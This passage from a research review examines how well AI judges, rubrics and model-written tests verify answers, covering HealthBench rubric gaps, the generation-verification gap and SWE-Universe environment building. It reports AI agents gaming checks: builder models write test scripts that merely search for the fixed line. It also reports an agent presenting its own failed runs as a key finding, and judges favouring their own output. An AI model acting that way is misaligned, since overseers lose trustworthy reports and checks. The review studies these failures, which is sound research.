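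In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria that warn against mistakes made no difference to the score. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics couldn't predict which mistakes would matter. Physicians also have trouble predicting this.

### Missing and mistaken criteria

Without its last line, the rubric for the child with an ear infection would give the answer that suggests aspirin a score of 0.80, the same as the answer that suggests ibuprofen, even though the judge would have marked every criterion correctly.

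*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often HealthBench has gaps like this. OpenAI's o3 answered 500 of its questions, and a second model inserted a single clinical error into each copy of the answers, making 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers. Clinicians and medical students reviewed a separate sample of altered answers, including one that recommended aspirin for a child's ear infection. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

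The most common result was a tie between the original answer and the altered one. If each tie counts as half, the original scored higher in 59.9% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a rubric that didn't detect the errors. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of 525 questions from clinicians, has only about two criteria per question, and its result was close to 50%.

Farrow and colleagues graded a similar set of pairs with two other judge models, and ties were still the most common result, so the main problem was the criteria rather than the judge model. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics missed most often, although every reviewer thought a wrong dose could change treatment. A doctor writing a rubric can require the right drug but can't list every wrong dose that a model might give.

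An automatic fact-checker could fill some of these gaps. The researchers tested one that looked up each claim in 380 pairs of answers with tied scores. It caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

Some criteria are mistaken. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 28 (about 3%) contradicted the guidelines and 67 (about 7%) had no support in them. A language model did most of the checking, and the researchers estimate that it was wrong at most 3% of the time.

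Hisada and colleagues found similar faults in the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted eight points for good first-aid advice, apparently because someone had reversed the sign. Another rubric awarded seven points for advising the patient to stop a medicine and also deducted ten for the same advice. Over a third of the problems the team corrected came from defects in the original rubrics.

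A criterion can also be right in one country and wrong in another. In a HealthBench conversation about chest pain, an answer earns nine points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. Researchers translated the conversation and its rubric into Japanese and collected 54 answers from 18 models. None met the criterion. When physicians changed the number to 119, which is correct in Japan, 48 of the same 54 answers met it. Adapting rubrics in this way changed many verdicts but left the ranking of the models largely the same. Ding found a similar pattern when removing flawed tests from a coding benchmark.

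Even a rubric with no mistakes may require more than a competent expert would write. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, physicians answered 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded these answers, which met only 34% of the criteria. The 11 models in the main test met between 40% and 52%, but a judge model graded their answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Answer length may explain part of the difference, since longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes.

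### Judges that misapply a criterion

A judge can get a low F1 score without making mistakes, because where physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a vague criterion, any verdict will contradict one of them. To isolate one kind of judge error, Hisada and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B grade the same answers twice against 183 criteria whose wording had not changed. Its two verdicts differed 7.3% of the time. Since only one of two opposite verdicts can be right, at least 3.6% of its verdicts were wrong. The true error rate is probably higher, because a judge can also make the same mistake twice.

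Giving the judge time to reason didn't help. Qwen3.8-27B had an F1 of 0.851 when it answered directly and 0.825 or less when it reasoned first. Answering directly, it did as well as Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, which scored 0.850.

Researchers sometimes check a judge by comparing it with other judge models, which takes no expert time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a judge model in place of GDPval's experts and reported that three such models gave the same verdict in 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons. Judges that agree could still share the same bias. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way to clarify rubrics without human labels. The clearer rubrics made judge models agree more with each other, but no more with people.

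## Whether models judge answers better than they produce them

A judge model is most useful when it can recognise a good answer that it couldn't have written itself. Many people expect models to be able to do this because checking an answer often takes less work than finding one, as Wei observed of sudoku. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Some models have a large gap on some tasks and none on others, and researchers disagree about the gap partly because they measure it differently.

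### Two ways to measure the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what a model gains by judging its own answers. The model answers a problem many times, judges each answer, and discards the ones it judges to be wrong. In symbols,

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*),

where *f* is the model that answers, *g* is the model that judges, and *J* is the average true score of the answers. When a model judges its own work, *f* and *g* are the same.

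Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and when the model judges them, it passes 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of those it keeps are right. The gap between that and the original 40% is 17 percentage points.

The accuracy of the answers a model keeps is the precision of its verdicts. The gap between that accuracy and the accuracy of all its answers is therefore positive whenever the model passes right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, which is a weak requirement. For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right but passes 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so its verdicts are only a little better than coin tosses. It keeps 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 93% of the answers it keeps are right. The gap is 3 points, even though the model answers far better than it judges.

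A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. The first model gained 17 of a possible 60 points, or 29%, and the second gained 3.1 of a possible 10, or 31%. The second model has a slightly larger relative gap even though its verdicts are much less reliable, so neither version of the gap directly measures how well a model judges.

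Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, score the two skills separately. The generation score is the probability that the model gives the right answer to a question. The verification score is a weighted average of the TPR and the TNR:

verification score = (1 − *α*) × TPR + *α* × TNR,

where *α* is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. If only 10% are wrong, a model that accepts everything scores 90%. To correct for this, they subtract the score that a model could get by always giving the more common verdict.

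One example uses the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could give the right score for 50% of the games. When asked whether a proposed score was right, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong proposals, its accuracy is 84%, or 34 points better than guessing. Comparing 84% with 50% exaggerates how much better the model is at judging scores than producing them, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a final score.

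The model's verdicts are still useful. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model judges each claim, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time, only Bob's 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. These figures assume that its mistakes on the two claims are independent.

### Why checking might be easier

Davidson and colleagues divide gaps into three kinds. A factual gap resembles the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. "Is Paris the capital of France?" supplies the name, while "What is the capital of France?" requires the model to produce it. A computational gap occurs on problems like sudoku, where checking a solution takes fewer steps than finding it. An aesthetic gap is the difference between seeing that a play is brilliant and writing one. Aesthetic gaps are the hardest to measure because there is no agreed right answer.

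Computer scientists describe the computational gap between solving and checking with two classes of problems, P and NP. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. If the classes were the same, every problem whose solutions can be checked that quickly could also be solved that quickly. Computer scientists widely believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Davidson and colleagues write that solving is "provably harder" than checking for many problems, but for the problems they have in mind, a proof would require showing that P and NP differ.

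Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that a particular model has a gap between judging answers and producing them. The proof would concern how quickly the hardest cases get harder as problems grow, and most problems that models work on are of modest size. Song and colleagues tested for a gap with 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid, which an ordinary program can solve almost instantly. They also tested trivia questions, where they expected no gap, because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. The table gives the gaps for three Qwen-2 models in percentage points.

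| Size of model | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion weights | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| 72 billion weights | 8.8% | 17.0 | 41.5% | 0.3 |

Filtering almost tripled the largest model's accuracy on sudoku but did not help the smaller models, which failed at a check that takes a person a few seconds. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but rarely of people checking a sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

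On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in training, at least when the model reasoned in writing before scoring an answer from 1 to 10. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger for stronger judges and smaller for stronger answerers, whose mistakes are harder to spot. Iyengar found the same with the HumanEval tests.

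Combining different ways of asking for a verdict also helped. For the largest Qwen-2 model, each of three methods alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7. The methods' verdicts agreed only weakly, so each could catch some mistakes that the others missed.

Song and colleagues then trained models on the answers they had kept and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for both large and small models. The models' answers also became less varied, perhaps because the filtering had removed correct but unusual ones.

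### Learning to judge without learning to solve

A model can learn to judge solutions well even when it can't produce them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Nobody knows a quick way to find one in every large network, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

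The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes in which one was a Hamiltonian cycle and the other wasn't. They used the Bradley-Terry loss, as for an ordinary reward model. On pairs from new networks, the trained model scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. When they asked the same model to write a route, it never produced a valid one, even for networks it had trained on.

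This is surprising because the scores came from the model's own probability of writing each route. Razin and colleagues were studying implicit reward models, which use the formula

score = *β* × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before training),

where *β* is a fixed positive number. Suppose that before training, the model had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing either of two routes. If training raises the valid route's chance to two in a billion and leaves the other unchanged, the valid route gets the higher score, but the model will still almost never write it. The researchers prove that this can happen for a whole task. An implicit reward model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a set margin while its chance of writing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor.

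The proof shows that such a model can exist, and the experiment shows that training can get close to it on one task. The experiment was an easy test in that a guess is right half the time on a pair and the invalid routes came from a prepared dataset. The model never had to judge routes from a system that was trying to get a high score.

### Recognising facts and recalling them

Davidson and colleagues found large gaps between judging and producing answers on facts, while Song and colleagues found almost none on trivia. One likely reason is that the wrong answers came from different sources. Song's models judged their own answers, so every wrong answer was one the model had found plausible enough to write. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, and they note that an absurd capital of France, such as a fruit, is much easier to reject than a plausible one, such as London. The models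 also differed, as Song's dated from 2024 or earlier and had no training in following instructions. Anyone testing a judge should therefore use mistakes from the models it will have to judge, because prepared mistakes may make it look better than it is.

To see how a factual gap develops, Davidson and colleagues needed facts that no model had seen before. They invented 150 of them, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and wrote each one in ten different ways. They then trained models from four families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) at two sizes each, using only these statements. After each pass through the data, they asked three kinds of question:

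- What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari?
- Is Hoibalbali the cure?
- Is some other invented medicine the cure?

Every model learned to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed cure was right before it could name the cure itself. For a while, a model could judge proposed cures well above chance but almost never name the right one. With more training, this gap closed in every model except the smallest Phi model. Developers couldn't have seen the gap in the training loss, which may fall smoothly while the gap opens and closes.

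When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to judge proposed cures declined more slowly and then levelled off. A model may therefore still recognise facts it can no longer recall.

The last experiment matters most for judge models. The researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the old one and the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The researchers did not tell the models that the old answer was now wrong, and real news and research often omit this too. A judge model in this state could give full marks to an answer based on an outdated medical guideline, even though it would give the current advice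 if asked.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs in the United States. They asked the models whether a song had held a given rank in a given week. The models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that rank a week earlier or later than if it was picked at random from the top ten. The effect faded as the gap grew to five weeks. This is weaker evidence than the result with invented facts, because neighbouring weeks' charts are easy to confuse for other reasons.

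Giving these models more time to reason barely improved their accuracy on either kind of question. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept a proposed answer, whether right or wrong.

### Models that can't find their own mistakes

Other researchers expect models to produce answers better than they judge them. West, Lu and colleagues (2024) titled their paper *The Generative AI Paradox: "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand"*. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several early studies of reasoning that supported this view, finding that language models couldn't reliably tell whether their own answers were right. Models trained by RLVR, such as DeepSeek-R1, then began to write out checks of their earlier steps partway through a solution, but later analyses found that most of these checks had little effect on the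 final answer.

A possible explanation is that RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it does little to teach a model to judge answers as a separate skill. Chen and colleagues tested this by training two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy to solve mathematics problems in the usual way. They gave the other copy problems along with its own solutions, and rewarded it for correctly judging whether each solution was right. The correct verdicts came from an answer key, and half the solutions in each batch were right.

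The researchers then tested how well each copy judged another model's solutions and how well it solved problems itself. They averaged the solving results across six benchmarks.

| Size of model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
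| 3 billion weights | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems either left their judging unchanged or made it worse. Training them to judge made them about as good at solving as the usual method did, although they were never rewarded for solving problems. They also wrote shorter solutions. The largest model used only about a quarter as much text after training to judge.

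Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems doesn't improve its judging to the same degree, but their largest model is an exception. Its judging improved by 4.4 points when it was trained to solve, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained when it was trained to judge. The study tested only three small models, and only on mathematics, so it is hard to know whether larger models would generally show the same result.

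Chen and colleagues ran a test that bears directly on the early failures. They took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked models to continue from there. The model trained as a judge reached the right answer much more often than the one trained only to solve, which did little better than the untrained model. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best overall results, raising the largest model's average from 38.9% to 40.3%. At least for these models, the inability to find their own mistakes came partly from how people had trained them. But this training needed an answer key, so the test doesn't show how to train a judge for tasks without one.

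Current models are much better at finding faults, especially in other people's work. GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed errors in the solutions physicists had written for TheoPhysEval. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI-written reviews of journal articles with reviews by well-paid experts, which editors and authors had judged to be unusually good. The AI-written reviews were better on every measure the two researchers could construct. A review needs more than a correct verdict, so this comparison doesn't measure the gap between judging and producing answers, but the result would be hard to explain if models couldn't evaluate expert work.

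The same models still miss serious faults in their own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. To notice the mistake, it would have had to question its own decision from several steps earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's work, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise"), asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper.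 The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

### Preferring their own work

A model may also overrate its own answers even when it can judge answers written by others well. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own mathematics answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng describe self-preference, a bias in which a model scores its own text above other text that people consider equally good.

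A model that picks its own answer when judging isn't necessarily biased, since its answer may be the best one. Looking only at cases where its answer was wrong rules this out, but those cases are mostly hard questions, where any model's wrong answer might fool the judge. A fairer test replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks that answer just as often, it is bad at judging these questions but doesn't favor its own answers.

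Greater ability doesn't seem to remove a model's bias toward its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less prone to this bias and sometimes more so.

But models don't always prefer their own work. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier research in which models preferred stronger models' output to their own, though they couldn't produce work of that quality themselves. This is evidence for an aesthetic gap, and it suggests that self-preference may depend on whose work the model compares with its own.

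### Judging one answer and writing a verifier

In all of these experiments, a model judges an answer that it can see. But a model that writes a test suite or a specification has to decide what counts as right before it sees any answers. Razin and colleagues' definition of a verifier shows how demanding this is. For every problem in a task, a verifier must score every right answer above every wrong one. Their own trained model, which was 99.3% accurate on a sample of pairs, doesn't meet that standard.

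Suppose the task is to write a program that adds up the divisors of any whole number. One candidate program finds the divisors in pairs. For 120 it adds 1 and 120, then 2 and 60, and so on, and correctly gets 360. For 36 it counts 6 twice, because 6 × 6 is also a pair, and returns 97 instead of 91. A judge reading this program has to notice one mistake, while someone writing a test suite has to think of including a square number without seeing the program.

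The tests must also catch a program that is too slow for large numbers, and one that stores the answers for a few likely test numbers instead of calculating them. But they must pass every correct program, including one that uses a method the test author doesn't know or prints 360.0 where the author expected 360.

Mistakes by a judge and gaps in a test suite also have different consequences. A test suite without a square number passes every program with this fault, whereas a judge that overlooks the fault in one program may notice it in the next. Using a judge model instead of a test suite avoids planning ahead, but a judge that scores a whole training run has to be right about every kind of answer the run produces, including answers that earn high scores by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

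Writing a verifier isn't always the harder job. For Hamiltonian cycles, a few lines of code can check that a route visits every point once, follows existing links and returns to the start. Unlike the trained network, that program judges every possible route correctly. It is easy to write because the definition of a Hamiltonian cycle specifies exactly which routes count. A bug report or a patient's question doesn't define which answers are acceptable, so whoever writes the verifier has to work that out, along with how a wrong answer might pass.

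## Tests and training environments written by models

To write tests for a new problem, a model has to choose inputs that expose wrong programs and state the right output for each one. In some systems, the model only chooses the inputs, and the outputs come from running programs that people have already written. When a system invents the whole task, no such programs exist, so the accuracy of the tests depends on how well the model understood its own task.

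### Inputs from a model, outputs from people

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a contest problem that shows why random inputs aren't enough. A program receives a tree, a network that branches out from a single root, and must add up the distances from every point to the root. A slow program walks from each point to the root, one link at a time. If a random tree has 100,000 points and the average point is a dozen links from the root, this takes about 1.2 million steps, which is fast enough. If the same number of points form one long chain, it takes about 5 billion steps. A test suite needs a chain to catch the slow program, and a random generator will almost never produce one.

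Their system, HardTestGen, asks GPT-4o for inputs in four ways:

1. The model writes 10 short inputs itself, imitating the examples in the problem.
2. It writes a program that produces random inputs within the problem's limits. The system runs this program 20 times.
3. If the answers fall into categories, such as yes and no, the model replaces the second step with one program per category, so that the tests don't all have the same answer. The system runs each program 10 times.
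4. It describes several flawed solutions, works out when each would fail or run too slowly, and writes programs that produce such inputs. The system runs each of these 10 times too.

The long chain is the kind of input that the fourth step should produce.

Some of the inputs break the problem's rules, so GPT-4o also writes a program that checks whether an input is valid. GPT-4o is prompted to make the program check every guarantee in the problem about the input, unless the check would take too long.

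The system then gets the outputs by running up to eight human-written programs that are thought to be correct. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the system uses their shared outputs as the answer key. For about a quarter of the problems, comparing two outputs as text isn't enough, for example because the items in a list can come in any order. GPT-4o writes a comparison program for each of these problems, which is the only step where it helps decide which answers are right. The model cost $0.23 per problem, and the finished dataset has 26,600 problems.

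### How much the better tests helped

He and colleagues compared the tests' verdicts with the verdicts from the contest sites, which are accurate but take too long to obtain during training. The table shows the results for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model. TACO is an older dataset for which a model wrote extra inputs directly.

| Tests | Precision | TPR | Precision on the hardest problems |
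|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 17.8% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 10.8% |
| HardTestGen, step 1 only | 42.4% | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| HardTestGen, steps 1 to 3 | 64.7% | 92.0% | 47.7% |
| HardTestGen, all steps | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% |

The inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly made the weakest test suite. Nearly all of the improvement came from having GPT-4o write programs that generate inputs. These programs can produce far larger inputs than a model could reliably write out itself.

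He and colleagues report average gains of about 11 percentage points in precision and a similar amount in true positive rate. The gain in precision was smaller for better programs. On GPT-4o's programs, HardTestGen's precision was 93.2%, compared with 87.8% for TACO. On programs by human contestants, its precision was 79.1%, slightly below TACO's 81.5%, although it passed many more of the correct programs. The researchers think the results differ because large inputs are especially good at catching slow programs, and 30% of the models' wrong programs were too slow, compared with 15% of people's.

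They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on the same set of about 5,000 problems, using TACO's tests for one and HardTestGen's for the other. They tested both models on 105 new problems.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Problems solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 59 |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 60 |
| Trained with HardTestGen's tests | 39.4% | 68 |

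With one attempt, training with the better tests raised the success rate by less than a percentage point over the untrained model, which is too little to mean much on 105 problems. The difference with ten attempts is more convincing.

A later study did not find the same advantage. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, built their own version of HardTestGen and used it to train a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The model scored 65.3% on a coding benchmark, compared with 65.8% when it trained with tests that a model had written by a simpler method. Their version may have been worse than the original, or the larger model may have made fewer of the mistakes that HardTestGen catches.

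Their own method has a model write faulty programs that pass some but not all of the existing tests. It then gives the model these programs and has it write inputs meant to break them, keeping a new test only if it breaks at least one. Training with these tests raised the score to 68.4%. The training also gave a little credit to programs that passed only some of the tests, in case a few tests were wrong, but the score was still 67.8% without it.

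### When a generated test fails a correct program

When a program believed to be correct fails a new test, the program may be wrong rather than the test. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, when they wanted to reward models for writing fast programs. The tests in CodeContests took less than a tenth of a second on average, too little to measure speed reliably. They also let wrong programs through. In a sample of 257 problems, 81 had tests that passed more than 5% of the wrong programs.

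The researchers had a model write programs that produce inputs, as in HardTestGen, and ran each one to get a set of 15 inputs. They kept a set only if at least two verified human programs gave identical outputs for all 15. Some of the other verified programs still failed the new tests. Chambon and colleagues give three possible reasons:

- The input breaks the problem's rules, so the test is bad.
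- The test is good, and the program had a mistake that the old tests missed.
- The problem has several right outputs, and the test accepts only one of them.

Each case needs a different response, but the researchers can't tell from the failure alone which case it is. They set thresholds, which they tuned by studying examples by hand. They drop a test if more than 40% of the verified programs crash on it or give a different output. Otherwise they keep the test, and the programs that fail it no longer count as correct. They drop a problem if it loses more than a quarter of its correct programs this way.

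Suppose a problem has 20 verified programs. If nine give a different output from the others on a new test, the researchers discard the test. If six do, they keep the test at first, but the problem has then lost 30% of its verified programs, so they drop the problem. If three do, they keep the problem and conclude that the three programs were wrong. These guesses are sensible but will sometimes be mistaken. For example, the procedure would discard a valid test that exposed a mistake in half of the verified programs, even though such a test would be very valuable.

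Chambon and colleagues point out that stricter filtering, which would remove every problem on which the new tests caused many failures, might leave mostly easy problems whose old tests were already adequate. Of 3,928 problems with verified solutions, 2,723 remained after test generation and filtering.

They discard a correctness test if more than 20% of the verified programs exceed the time limit, but they can keep a speed test even if 90% do, because it still separates the fastest programs from the rest.

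Correct programs can give the same output on an input that breaks a problem's rules, so their agreement doesn't prove that the input is valid. Another correct program might crash on that input because it relied on the broken rule. Li and colleagues relied on agreement between correct programs for the tests they added to CodeContests, but Chambon and colleagues cite a later check in which only 67.1% of those tests had valid inputs. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected nearly all correct submissions.

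### Test scripts for real projects

SWE-bench's tests had to fail on the code before a real fix and pass on the code after it. To build such tasks from many more projects, someone has to install each one and work out how to run its tests, which differs from project to project. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, gave this job to an AI agent. They began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They removed very large changes and those without tests, and favoured those linked to an issue, which left about a million. Each one then goes through these steps:

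1. A model separates the changes to the tests from the fix itself.
2. The agent adds the new tests to the old code, installs what the project needs, and writes a script that should report failure or success. The script can run the programmers' tests or, if they are hard to run on their own, a new test that the agent writes.
3. The agent can switch the project between its broken and fixed versions to try the script on both.
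4. The system runs the finished script on both versions. If it doesn't fail on the broken one and pass on the fixed one, the agent has to try again.

On a set of pull requests kept aside for testing, this repeated checking raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

A script can meet the condition in the last step without testing anything. If the fix changes one line of code, a script that searches the file for the new line will fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one. As a verifier, it would reject a correct fix worded differently and accept a patch that pasted the line into a comment. Chen and colleagues call this hacking. They have a language model read each script and reject any that only search the text, so the agent has to write another.

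The study compared nine models as builders on 320 pull requests. Apparent success counts every script that distinguishes the two versions, while genuine success counts only those that the detector does not flag.

| Builder model | Apparent success | Genuine success | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Next-80A3 (trained for this job) | 82.5% | 78.4% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 7.2 |
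| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.6% | 75.6% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 69.7% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.6% | 66.9% | 4.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1% | 58.4% | 5.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 61.9% | 54.7% | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.4% | 54.1% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 55.6% | 48.8% | 6.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest apparent success, but more than a tenth of its successful scripts tested nothing. The top two models on genuine success are only two pull requests apart, which is practically a tie. The comparison may favour the Qwen model, because it powers the detector in the researchers' system and its training examples excluded hacked scripts.

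In the full run, 75.9% of builds succeeded and got past the detector. Adding tasks from pull requests with no linked issue brought the total to 807,693 environments from 52,960 repositories, about 350 times as many tasks as SWE-bench had.

A script that runs the code can still be a bad verifier. Chen and colleagues found vague descriptions and tests that didn't match them, the same faults that OpenAI's reviewers found in SWE-bench. They built another agent to judge the quality of each task, and it agreed with human labels 78.72% of the time. At that rate it would misjudge about 170,000 of the 807,693 tasks. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the agent more often passes bad tasks or fails good ones. The agent rated the dataset about as good as SWE-rebench, an earlier dataset 38 times smaller.

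Despite these faults, reinforcement learning on the environments raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights from about 32% to 42% on a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages. Chen and colleagues didn't train a second model on environments with better or worse scripts, so the result doesn't show how much the remaining faults reduced the gain.

The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter check for a similar system. SWE-Universe relies on the script's final success or failure signal, which the script can send without running the intended tests. KwaiKAT's system instead reads the detailed test results. It accepts an environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and the results are the same each time. A model also rewrites each task description using the fix and the tests, and adds any names that a solution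 must use. This could prevent failures like the one caused by the hidden function name in the pylint task. The team built more than 100,000 environments, and improvements raised the system's success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%.

### Puzzles and websites invented from scratch

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had a model invent the tasks as well. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topics, such as "time scheduling" and "graph coloring", and asked for eight puzzles on each. For every puzzle, the model wrote the text of the question, a verifier in code, and a program that generates examples at five levels of difficulty.

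One puzzle asks for the cheapest route from the top left to the bottom right of a grid, moving only right or down and adding up the numbers along the way. One example is this 4 × 4 grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| **Row 3** | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| **Row 4** | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The route with the lowest total, 24, goes down the left side and along the bottom. The verifier computes this by finding the lowest total for reaching each square in turn, then compares the result with the model's answer.

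There were no human solutions to check these verifiers against. A judge model read the code and the questions, and sent faulty puzzles back for one revision. The researchers then had Claude attempt the puzzles and kept only those where its success rate fell as the difficulty rose. This removes verifiers that pass or fail everything. 418 puzzles passed all the checks.

But some wrong verifiers would pass this check too. Suppose a verifier found its route by always stepping to the smaller neighbouring number. On the grid above, it would get a total of 25 and reject the correct answer. This shortcut often finds the route with the lowest total on a small grid, but rarely on a large one. So correct answers would fail more often at higher levels, which is the pattern the researchers were looking for.

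Training on the puzzles improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every benchmark they reported:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The second gain is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the most common answer to each kind of task scores 13.1%. A model also produced some of the topics after seeing problems from BIG-Bench Hard, which may have raised the score on that benchmark, although the topics were only a word or two long. The gains in mathematics don't have this problem.

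The researchers expected verifiers to work better than answer keys because checking is often easier than solving. They tested this by training with three kinds of reward. On BIG-Bench Hard, the trained model scored 75.2% with verifiers, 74.9% with answers Claude had computed by writing code, and 68.8% with answers Claude had reasoned out in words. Almost all of the gain came from writing code, and checking instead of solving added very little. That makes sense for the grid puzzle, whose verifier has to solve the puzzle anyway.

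Invented tasks can also be impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model create 500 websites, including shops, banks and government services, and tasks for an AI agent to carry out on them. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Some links led nowhere, and some pages lacked a button that the task needed.

The researchers built a system in which programs and language models look for these defects and repair them. It stops once it finds no serious defects and every task has a sequence of actions that completes it.

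| Method of checking | Tasks that can be completed | Tasks that people completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One GPT-4 check | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Full system | 94.8% | 91.4% |

Fixed rules can find a broken link but often fail to detect a missing step in a longer process. A small agent trained with the full system completed 58.7% of tasks on new generated sites, but only 38.5% when trained without the check for impossible tasks.

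The system judges success from the site's database, so an agent can't pass by producing a page that only looks right. But the model also wrote the condition that the database must meet. A task might say to cancel the later of two bookings while the condition requires the earlier one to be gone. The task would still count as possible because some sequence of actions meets the condition, but an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

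### When one model writes both the solution and the tests

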